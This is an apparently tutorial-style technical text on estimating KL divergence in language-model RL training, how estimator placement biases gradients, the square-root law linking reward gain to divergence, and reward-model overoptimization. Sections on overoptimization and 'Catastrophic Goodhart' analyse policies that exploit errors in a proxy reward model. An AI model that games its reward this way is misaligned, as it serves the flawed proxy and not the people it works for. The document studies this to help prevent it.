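| | Bias at KL 0.005 | Deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Deviation at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005 nats, k1 needs about 40,000 samples to reduce its standard deviation to 10 percent of the true value, while k3 needs about 200. At 0.5 nats, k2 overestimates the divergence by a quarter, and k3 has a slightly smaller standard deviation. Schulman therefore concluded that k3 appears to be a strictly better estimator than k2.

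Schulman explains k2's low bias by describing its average as an f-divergence, which is not quite right. An f-divergence is an average of f(ρ) for some convex function f, but ½(log x)² is convex only up to x = e, beyond which its second derivative, (1 − log x)/x², is negative. Any token whose probability has fallen below about 37 percent of its reference value lies outside that range. The argument about small changes still holds because it depends only on the curvature at x = 1, but general properties of f-divergences can fail. For example, merging two outcomes can never increase an f-divergence, but it can increase the average of k2. Suppose that π_θ gives two tokens probability 0.01 each and π_ref gives them 0.1 and 0.5. They contribute 0.103 to the average of k2 as separate tokens and 0.116 when merged.

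The tangent-line idea also gives an estimator of forward KL, ρ log ρ − (ρ − 1), computed on samples from the trained policy. In the example it averages 0.085, the correct value of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). It is reliable only if π_θ still produces outcomes that are likely under π_ref often enough.

### Why k3 fails on whole responses

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on language models. Their reference was GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews, and they used DPO to train it to write positive ones. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, which were the first few tokens of reviews. The DPO model's KL from the reference came to 6.76 nats.

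This test used one response per prompt, and ρ was the probability ratio of the whole response. The standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The average of k3 was 6.28 rather than 6.76.

This result need not contradict Schulman's advice, because the two tests took place at very different divergences. For his normal distributions, if the true KL is d, the exact variances are 2d for k1 and e^(2d) − 1 − 2d for k3. k3 is therefore more precise only while d is below about 0.63 nats. At d = 6.76, k1 would have a standard deviation of 3.7 nats and k3 one of about 860. Responses are not normally distributed, but the prediction for k1 fits well. If 0.16 is the standard deviation of an average over 512 prompts, the standard deviation for a single response is about 0.16 × √512 ≈ 3.6 nats.

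The trouble comes from responses, here negative reviews, that are likely under the reference but that training has made rare under π_θ. When π_θ does produce one, ρ is enormous. The instability was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the reference is most likely to continue with a negative review. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Too few rare responses in the sample would have the same effect, since sampled ratios averaging 0.52 instead of 1 would produce the shortfall of 0.48.

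They also tried the control variate with the best λ, estimated from 1,000 samples. The standard deviation returned to 0.16, no better than k1's, as the formula for normal distributions predicts. At a divergence of 6.76 nats, the best λ is nearly zero, so the control variate has almost no effect.

Training libraries usually compute k3 for each token and sum the results. The KL at each token is typically a small fraction of a nat, which is the range where Schulman's advice applies. Amini and colleagues did not test token-level k3, so their figure of 2.54 is evidence against using k3 on response probabilities but not against the way GRPO uses it.

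### Averaging over the next token

At every position, the model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, but the single-sample estimators use only the one it happened to produce. Amini and colleagues propose using all of them. Their estimator samples a response as before, but replaces the log-ratio at each position with the exact token KL at that prefix:

Σ_n KL( π_θ(· | h_n) ‖ π_ref(· | h_n) ), with each prefix h_n taken from the sampled response.

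This estimator is unbiased by the chain rule for sequence KL, and every term is non-negative. Statisticians call the technique Rao-Blackwellization, after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell. It averages out part of an estimator's randomness exactly to reduce its variance.

In the earlier two-token example, the sequence KL is 0.383 nats, and the policies disagree about the second token only after C. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.092 for any response that begins with A or B, and 1.548 for any that begins with C. Its standard deviation is 0.58, compared with 1.11 for k1 and 0.83 for k3 summed over tokens. All the remaining variation comes from whether the sampled response begins with C.

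In the movie-review test, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision.

Amini and colleagues state that the variance of the Rao-Blackwellized estimator can never exceed that of k1. This holds at each position separately, but it can fail for the sum. Suppose π_θ writes A or B with equal probability, followed by a fixed ending. The reference gives A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75, then gives the ending 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. Both responses have a reference probability of 0.225, so k1 is always 0.80 nats. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.25 after A and 1.35 after B. In k1, the first token's log-ratio cancels the variation in the ending's log-ratio, and averaging over the first token removes that cancellation. An exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model, and the measured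 variance did fall, but a reduction is not guaranteed.

The extra arithmetic is small, because the model already computes the whole next-token distribution to sample from it. The obstacle is memory, because a response of 2,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 involves 300 million probabilities for each policy, or about 600 megabytes in 16-bit numbers.

Amini and colleagues also derived a matching estimator of the gradient and trained with it, again on positive movie reviews. Over five runs with each estimator, those using k1 ended with widely different rewards and divergences, while those using the new estimator gave consistently high rewards at moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at penalty weights β from 0.01 to 0.1 and marked the Pareto frontier, the models for which no other model had both higher reward and lower KL. Models trained with the new estimator made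 up 76 percent of the frontier, and 95 percent of the part below 5 nats. If the estimators were equally good, we would expect about half. Comparing whole frontiers is fairer than comparing runs at a single β, because an estimator gains no advantage just from keeping the policy closer to the reference or letting it move further away. The evidence is limited to one small model and one simple task.

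Later work sums over only the k most probable tokens, which keeps most of the benefit and uses a fraction of the memory. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call their version TIKE in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*. They report that it tracks the exact token KL closely, has much less gradient noise than single-sample estimators, and gives better results on several benchmarks.

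Cutting off the sum after the top k tokens biases the estimate. In the three-token example, the two most probable tokens under π_θ are A and B, and their terms sum to −0.047, while the full sum, including C's term, is 0.092. *EMA Policy Gradient* corrects this by adding an estimate of the tail. It draws one token from outside the top k and multiplies its log-ratio by the total probability of the tail. The result is unbiased for any k. With k = 0 it is an ordinary single-sample estimator, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact token KL.

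Dropping the tail term can make little difference in practice. With k = 32, a model trained on question answering with search averaged 42.3 percent accuracy with the tail term and 42.2 percent without it. In a synthetic test in the same paper, the truncated sum had a lower gradient error in small batches because its bias added less error than the noise from the tail term.

### Two terms in the gradient

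Training does not use the value of the KL directly. It uses the gradient, and an estimator with the right average can have a gradient that is wrong on average. Let K(y) be any estimator, and let s(y) again be the score, ∇ log π_θ(y). Changing θ changes both the value of K for a given response and the probability of sampling that response. Differentiating Σ π_θ(y) K(y) therefore gives

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K · s].

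Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call E[∇K] the path-wise derivative and E[K · s] the score-function derivative. When a training program puts the estimate in the reward, as PPO does, it treats the estimate as a constant, so the update contains only the score-function part. When the program puts the estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, automatic differentiation differentiates K for the sampled tokens but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so the update contains only the path-wise part.

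For a single token, the four combinations of k1 and k3 with reward and loss work out as follows.

Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient because the path-wise term it omits is zero in expectation: E[∇ log π_θ] = Σ π_θ ∇ log π_θ = ∇ Σ π_θ = ∇1 = 0.

**k1 in the loss** gives only that path-wise part, which averages to zero, so the penalty has no average effect at any β. Each sample still contributes a nonzero gradient, so a larger β adds more noise.

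When k3 is used in the loss, each sample contributes the gradient (1 − ρ)s. The average of s under π_θ is zero, so the expected gradient is −E[ρ s]. Multiplying by ρ turns an average over π_θ into an average over π_ref, so this equals −E_ref[∇ log π_θ], the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). Training with k3 in the loss therefore minimizes forward KL, even though k3 estimates reverse KL.

Putting k3 in the reward gives the gradient E[−log ρ · s] + E[ρ s], since the −1 term averages to zero. This is the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL.

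The table shows the size of these differences in the three-token example. Each entry is the average gradient of the penalty, at β = 1, with respect to a token's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry raises the token's logit.

| Estimator and placement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | −0.214 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
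| k1 in the reward | −0.214 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.214 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.014 | −0.006 | 0.020 |
| k3 in both | −0.214 | 0.094 | 0.120 |

k2, the only one of the three with a biased value, has the correct gradient when it is in the loss. Differentiating ½(log ρ)² gives −log ρ · s, which is exactly what k1 contributes through the reward.

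k3 in the reward performs worst because its values are never negative. The policy produces A less often than the reference does, and the negative k1 for A is what tells training to produce more of it. k3 charges the policy for A and B almost equally, so that signal nearly disappears. Far from the reference the result is worse still. Take the policy (0.8, 0.0001, 0.1999) from the earlier comparison of the two directions, which has almost stopped producing B. Its reverse KL from the reference is 0.245 and its forward KL 1.357, so the quantity that this placement minimizes is −1.11. The "penalty" favours a policy that abandons what the reference does, and more strongly the more completely it does so.

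*EMA Policy Gradient* corrects the gradient of k3 by multiplying the estimate by π_θ(y)/c, where c is the current value of π_θ(y), treated as a constant. The factor equals 1, so it leaves the estimate unchanged, but its gradient is s, so differentiating the product restores the missing score-function part. The paper corrects its top-k estimator in a similar way, because the uncorrected gradient would also push probability out of the top k tokens and into the tail.

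### Charging a token for what follows it

In a longer response, a token also affects which prefixes come later, and so how much divergence the later tokens add. Write ℓ_n for the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of token n, and s_n for the gradient of that token's log-probability. The gradient of the sequence KL is

E[ Σ_n (ℓ_n + ℓ_{n+1} + ℓ_{n+2} + …) s_n ],

whereas an exact token KL in the loss gives

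E[ Σ_n ℓ_n s_n ].

The sequence-level version attributes to each token all the divergence after it, while the token-level version treats the prefix as fixed. Putting k3 in the loss also treats the prefix as fixed, so the update follows the token-level forward KL at prefixes sampled from π_θ, not the forward KL between whole responses.

In the two-token example, C leads to a second token at which the KL divergence between the policies is 1.456 nats. For the first token, the token-level gradient is again (−0.214, 0.094, 0.120), while the sequence-level gradient is (−0.360, 0.007, 0.353). A gradient descent step with the sequence-level gradient therefore lowers C's logit about three times as much and barely changes B's.

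*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* argues that the loss-side penalty in GRPO is wrong for this reason even when the samples are fresh. Moving the KL into the reward would restore the missing part, but GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts the penalty. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only through the KL, and the division scales those differences up to a fixed size, however small β is. More generally, the paper shows that with right-or-wrong rewards the division makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99, so GRPO magnifies a small change in reward about five times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

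The paper's remedy is to compute GRPO's advantage from the original reward, then subtract β times the sum of log-ratios from each token onward. This needs no extra passes through the model. The paper reports that in its main large-model experiment, the model trained this way solved more prompts at least once in 16 attempts than the one trained with the usual loss-side penalty, and drifted less.

*EMA Policy Gradient* accepts that the sequence-level gradient is the correct one for the stated objective but argues for the token-level gradient. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so the sequence-level gradient penalizes an early token for divergence at all the tokens that follow, and a reliable verifier makes that much restraint unnecessary. As evidence, the paper compares methods on the search task. WARP, an earlier method that combines a sequence-level KL with a moving-average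 reference, averaged 10.6 percent accuracy. Ordinary GRPO reached 31.2 percent, and GRPO with a moving-average reference and token-level k3 reached 34.8 percent. The gap between WARP and ordinary GRPO is so large that WARP's KL term probably doesn't explain all of it. The same β also gives a much stronger penalty when it multiplies a sum over all later tokens.

Within the token-level approach, replacing k3 with the top-k forward KL raised accuracy from 34.8 to 42.3 percent. Since the gradient of k3 already matches that of the forward KL on average, the gain probably comes from lower noise rather than a different target. The top-k reverse KL reached only 36.4 percent, but keeping the push towards the tail as a deliberate regularizer raised it to 42.5 percent.

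### What happens in training

According to Shah and colleagues, Tang and Munos had identified several of these biases mathematically in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). Shah and colleagues tested whether these biases matter in practice, taking the sequence-level reverse KL as the target. They first checked the theory on a small model that writes binary sequences, whose exact gradient they could compute. Only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest.

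They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training used fresh samples and RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method that compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt.

k1 in the loss should have behaved like training with no penalty. In several runs it made training unstable instead. Llama became unstable at every weight except 0.1, and Qwen at β = 1, though the paper's text and one of its captions disagree about Qwen at 0.1. The researchers suggest that the zero-average term was adding noise. k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every weight. They attribute this to its bias and variance, and the reversed forward-KL term is a likely reason why the bias is so harmful.

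k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward both trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave more accurate models. The researchers tested each model on two mathematics benchmarks close to the training problems and on three sets of college science questions. The table gives the average relative improvement of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss.

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.21% | 19.06% |
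| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues summarize the pattern as better performance both in and out of domain. Both models improve, but they differ in where the benefit is largest, so there is little support for a general claim that an unbiased gradient helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

In a more direct test of the gradient explanation, the researchers put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which should restore the correct gradient, and trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This performed about as well as k1 in the reward and better than k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions.

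Comparing the two stable arrangements at a fixed β still has a weakness, because the same β can restrain the policy more in one than in the other. Raising β lowered accuracy in both, and k3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference in forward KL, so it may simply have been the tighter constraint. Shah and colleagues say that neither this difference in KL nor a difference in entropy directly explains the gap in accuracy. Plotting accuracy against measured KL at many values of β, as Amini and colleagues did for reward, would show whether the gap comes from the tighter constraint or from the arrangement itself.

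The experiments also give little reason to use a KL penalty when samples are fresh and a verifier supplies the reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, trained to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, did best with no penalty.

### Samples from an older policy

In practice, the samples often come from an earlier version of the policy, π_old, rather than the policy in training, because generating text in large batches or on separate machines is much faster. To estimate the current KL from these samples, Amini and colleagues multiply each response's estimate by the importance weight π_θ(y)/π_old(y). This is unbiased, but the weight is a product over all tokens, so it varies widely for long responses. If each token's log-probability changes by about 0.05, independently and in either direction, the total over 2,000 tokens typically changes by about 2.2, which multiplies or divides the weight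 by about nine.

Weighting each token separately keeps the weights close to 1 but doesn't correct for the prefix having been sampled from π_old. The exact token KL needs no token weight because it averages over the whole vocabulary under π_θ, but its prefixes still come from π_old.

Importance weights can also change what training minimizes. According to Shah and colleagues, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* notes that multiplying k1 or k3 by the token weight in the loss gives the correct gradient of the token-level reverse KL. This works because the program differentiates the weight too, which supplies the score-function part. If the code treats the weight as a constant, the gradient of k1 again averages zero and the gradient of k3 again follows forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* therefore keeps the importance weight constant and uses its separate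 factor of 1 to correct the gradient, so that reweighting old samples cannot accidentally change the direction of the KL.

Amini and colleagues warn of a related mistake in PPO, which is to replace each sampled log-ratio in the penalty with an exact token-level KL. PPO implementations usually compute the log-ratio between π_old and π_ref when they sample, and then reuse it. Its weighted average equals KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_θ ‖ π_old). PPO's clipping already limits the omitted term, the distance from the old policy, so this shortcut is reasonable. Replacing each log-ratio with the exact token-level KL(π_old ‖ π_ref) to reduce noise is a mistake because that KL is the same whichever token π_θ chooses at that position. The penalty at that position therefore doesn't reflect how far the chosen token's probability departs from the reference. In a one-token response, the gradient of the penalty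 would be exactly zero.

Shah and colleagues also tested training on deliberately stale samples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level lets the sampling policy fall further behind the policy being trained. They used a penalty weight of 0.005 and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at level 10.

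All four arrangements have biased gradients under these conditions. Training was still stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but not with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. For the Qwen2.5-7B model, k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test, although the researchers report this in a chart without average gains. The penalty was therefore useful here, though it had been unnecessary or harmful with fresh samples. It probably helped partly by limiting how far the policy could move from the one that generated its training data. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference to the current policy can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

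## How much reward a given divergence buys

Developers let a model diverge from its reference policy to increase its expected reward. How much a nat of divergence can increase it depends on how widely reward varies among the reference's own responses. If they all had the same reward, shifting probability between them would not increase the expected reward.

### The square-root law

At any given divergence, no policy earns more than the optimal policy π_ref exp(R/β)/Z, so the optimal policies for different β mark out the best available exchange of nats for reward. Let t = 1/β, and let μ and Var(R) be the mean and variance of the reward over the reference's responses to one prompt. When β is large, t is small and

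log Z = log E_ref[ exp(tR) ] ≈ μt + ½ Var(R) t².

The optimal policy's expected reward is the derivative of log Z with respect to t, which is about μ + Var(R) t. Its KL from the reference is the average of log(π*/π_ref) = tR − log Z, which comes to about ½ Var(R) t². In terms of β,

reward gain ≈ Var(R)/β, KL ≈ Var(R)/(2β²), and therefore reward gain ≈ √( 2 Var(R) · KL ).

Doubling the reward gain takes four times the divergence. The slope of reward against divergence is exactly β at each optimum, so when a developer lowers β, the policy moves further from the reference and each additional nat of divergence adds less reward.

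In the three-response example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and Var(R) is 0.44, the approximation is accurate for large β and gets worse as β falls.

| β | KL (nats) | Reward gain | √(2 Var(R) · KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.620 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 2.105 | 1.560 | 1.361 |

The formula underestimates the gain because this reward is skewed: most responses earn 0 and a few earn 2. The next term of the expansion adds m₃ · KL/(3 Var(R)), where m₃ is the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean, here 0.408. With this term, the estimate at β = 4 is 0.123, which matches the true gain, but the estimate at β = 1 is 0.647, which is slightly too high. The gain cannot exceed 1.6 at any KL, because the best response earns 2 and the reference averages 0.4.

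If the reward is normally distributed under the reference, the law is exact at every β. Multiplying a normal density by exp(tR) and renormalizing gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean higher by Var(R) t, and the KL between the two is exactly ½ Var(R) t². If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of half a nat raises the mean reward by 1 unit, 2 nats raise it by 2 units and 8 nats by 4. The reference would score at least 4 units above its mean about once in 30,000 responses.

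Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that no policy can gain more than √(2 Var(R) · KL) when rewards are normal. The penalized objective never exceeds β log Z, which for normal rewards is μ + ½ Var(R) t, where t = 1/β. The gain is therefore at most KL/t + ½ Var(R) t for every positive t, and the minimum of this bound over t is √(2 Var(R) · KL).

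When training covers many prompts, the relevant variance is the variance in reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model may score answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones, but no policy can gain reward from that difference, because the policy has no effect on which prompts appear.

### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* can also raise the reward, without any training. It draws n responses from the reference, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This procedure is itself a policy, and a widely used formula gives its KL divergence from the reference as log n − (n − 1)/n.

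To derive it, replace each response by its percentile u, the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher. If no two responses tie and each has a negligible probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. The largest of n uniform draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log( n uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under that density. At n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

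Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Each response has positive probability, so it covers an interval of percentiles. Treating that interval as one outcome discards the differences within it, which can only lower the KL divergence. The formula is exact at n = 1, and for larger n it becomes exact only as the largest response probability approaches zero. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.005 nats for n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

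The formula's error can be large for short or predictable answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, whose best-of-n KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Ties also make the formula overestimate the KL. If a verifier marks answers right or wrong and the reference is right 10 percent of the time, best-of-16 is right 81 percent of the time at a KL of 1.42 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

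With normally distributed rewards and very rare responses, best-of-n comes close to the square-root limit:

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Other ways of selecting responses gain less reward for the same KL. Beirami and colleagues analyze one alternative, which samples until a response passes a fixed reward threshold. Its KL is log(1/w), where w is the share of the reference's responses that pass. When the threshold is set so that the KL is again 1.84 nats, the average gain is 1.52 standard deviations instead of 1.77.

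### Reward against √KL during training

The law describes ideal policies, but reinforcement learning often follows a similar curve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In each run, reward was roughly linear in the square root of the KL from the initial policy, with roughly the same slope across sizes.

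*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a series expansion to explain why reward grows roughly linearly with √KL. The KL is at its minimum at the initial policy, so a small change in the policy raises it in proportion to the square of the change. The initial policy was not optimized for reward, so the reward changes in proportion to the change itself, and hence to √KL. The paper infers that most of RLHF takes place where changes to the policy are small.

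The argument covers any small change, including one that is far from optimal. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + εg(y), where g averages zero under the reference. The reward gain is ε times the covariance of g and R, the KL is about ½ε² Var(g), and so

reward gain ≈ corr(g, R) · √( 2 Var(R) · KL ).

The correlation is 1 only when g rises linearly with the reward. A run that also changes wording, length or format in ways that do not affect the reward still gets a straight line, but with a smaller slope. This matters for the runs of Bai and colleagues, which were nearly unpenalized. They set β to 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually under 0.1 reward units, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

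Normally distributed rewards give a straight line however far the policy moves, so a straight line is weaker evidence of small changes than they took it to be. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. For normal rewards, a line with slope √(2 Var(R)) is such a limit, but skewed rewards can exceed it, as in the three-response example.

These results concern the score from the reward model used in training. Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training. Later the held-out model gave lower scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the model it was trained against.

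### Overoptimization

*Overoptimization* occurs when a policy's proxy reward, the score it is trained to increase, keeps rising while its true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

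They expressed the results in terms of the distance d = √KL from the initial policy. With fitted constants a and b, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d), reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). That is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point.

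The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero gain at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger distance.

A weak proxy alone would not make the true reward fall. If a policy tilts the reference by a proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, the true gain is 0.8 times the square-root limit, and it keeps growing with the divergence as long as that correlation holds at higher rewards. Gao and colleagues show that a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent normal noise behaves this way. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the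 proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning reached and passed its peak gold score at a much higher KL than best-of-n did. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized. A policy can diverge by many nats through changes that affect neither score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

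"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no lasting benefit from a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to training settings. It also does not explain why PPO's built-in limit on moving away from its recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial one.

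Their formula suggests that collecting fresh feedback helps more. If developers train a new reward model k times along the way, the final gold score rises by b d log k, and the KL at the peak grows by a factor of k². This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers expected to fail beyond some number of rounds.

### What later work confirmed and changed

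DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses.

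Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL continued to rise. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones and overoptimized almost immediately. IPO declined less, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Its quadratic loss stops rewarding a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a fixed margin. Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to summary quality, so a developer cannot find the peak by watching the training loss.

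The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. Win rates rise and then fall as KL grows in this new setting too, but the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) qualifies the finding that the penalty does not help. It compared well-tuned training with a KL penalty to training that dropped the reference and regularized only with an entropy bonus. With the penalty, the KL rose quickly at first and then slowly, and training remained stable. Without a reference, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized severely at KL values that the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. Gao and colleagues had seen gold scores peak at almost the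 same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but the Pythia results suggest that a safe KL budget for one model may not transfer to another. The penalty may not improve the gold score at a given KL, but it can still keep an unmonitored run from drifting past the peak.

Small differences between methods are also hard to detect. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty weight and plotted each model's final reward against its final KL. Reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

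Aouad and colleagues studied how the useful KL depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data cannot distinguish any other response from average. A policy therefore cannot gain more than the best of those 2M responses offers. Combined with the KL limit, this gives a gain of at most √( 2 Var(R) · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the data sets the limit once KL exceeds about 13 nats if p is 1, or about 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Further divergence adds no reward, but it also does no harm if the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, so the falling curves come from worse proxies.

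They tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n and reweighted samples but no policy training. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew much more like √(log M) than like √M or M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 percent, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the growth may therefore come from broader prompt coverage rather than from more comparisons.

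*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a softened best-of-n that also chooses among the n candidates at random, with weights that rise exponentially with reward. Always taking the top candidate would be better if the reward model were perfect, but when it has errors, the paper's bound on true reward is highest at an intermediate sharpness, because sharper selection increases both the possible gain and the exposure to those errors.

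### When reward errors have heavy tails

The square-root law requires the average of exp(R/β) under the reference to be finite. For a *heavy-tailed* reward, this average is infinite at every β because the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for such rewards, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL shrinks to zero.

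Their construction picks a high threshold T and moves a small amount of probability, c/T, onto responses that score above T, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Expected reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/T of responses now scores above T. The KL is at most about (c/T) log(1/P(R > T)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than T, so this bound goes to zero as T increases.

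Take a reward for which P(R > T) = T⁻³ for T of at least 1, and let c = 10.

| Threshold T | Probability moved | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

With a normal reward of the same variance, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy's true quality barely changes, because it behaves like the reference on all but a tiny fraction of responses. No positive β prevents this, because increasing c always improves the penalized objective, which therefore has no maximum.

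Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find such a policy, since many others also score well. With an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that both reward and KL grow large. They consider the failure more likely when a controller holds the KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score only by making its rare exploits more extreme or by sacrificing quality elsewhere. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, they prove that lowering β instead makes the true reward grow without bound.

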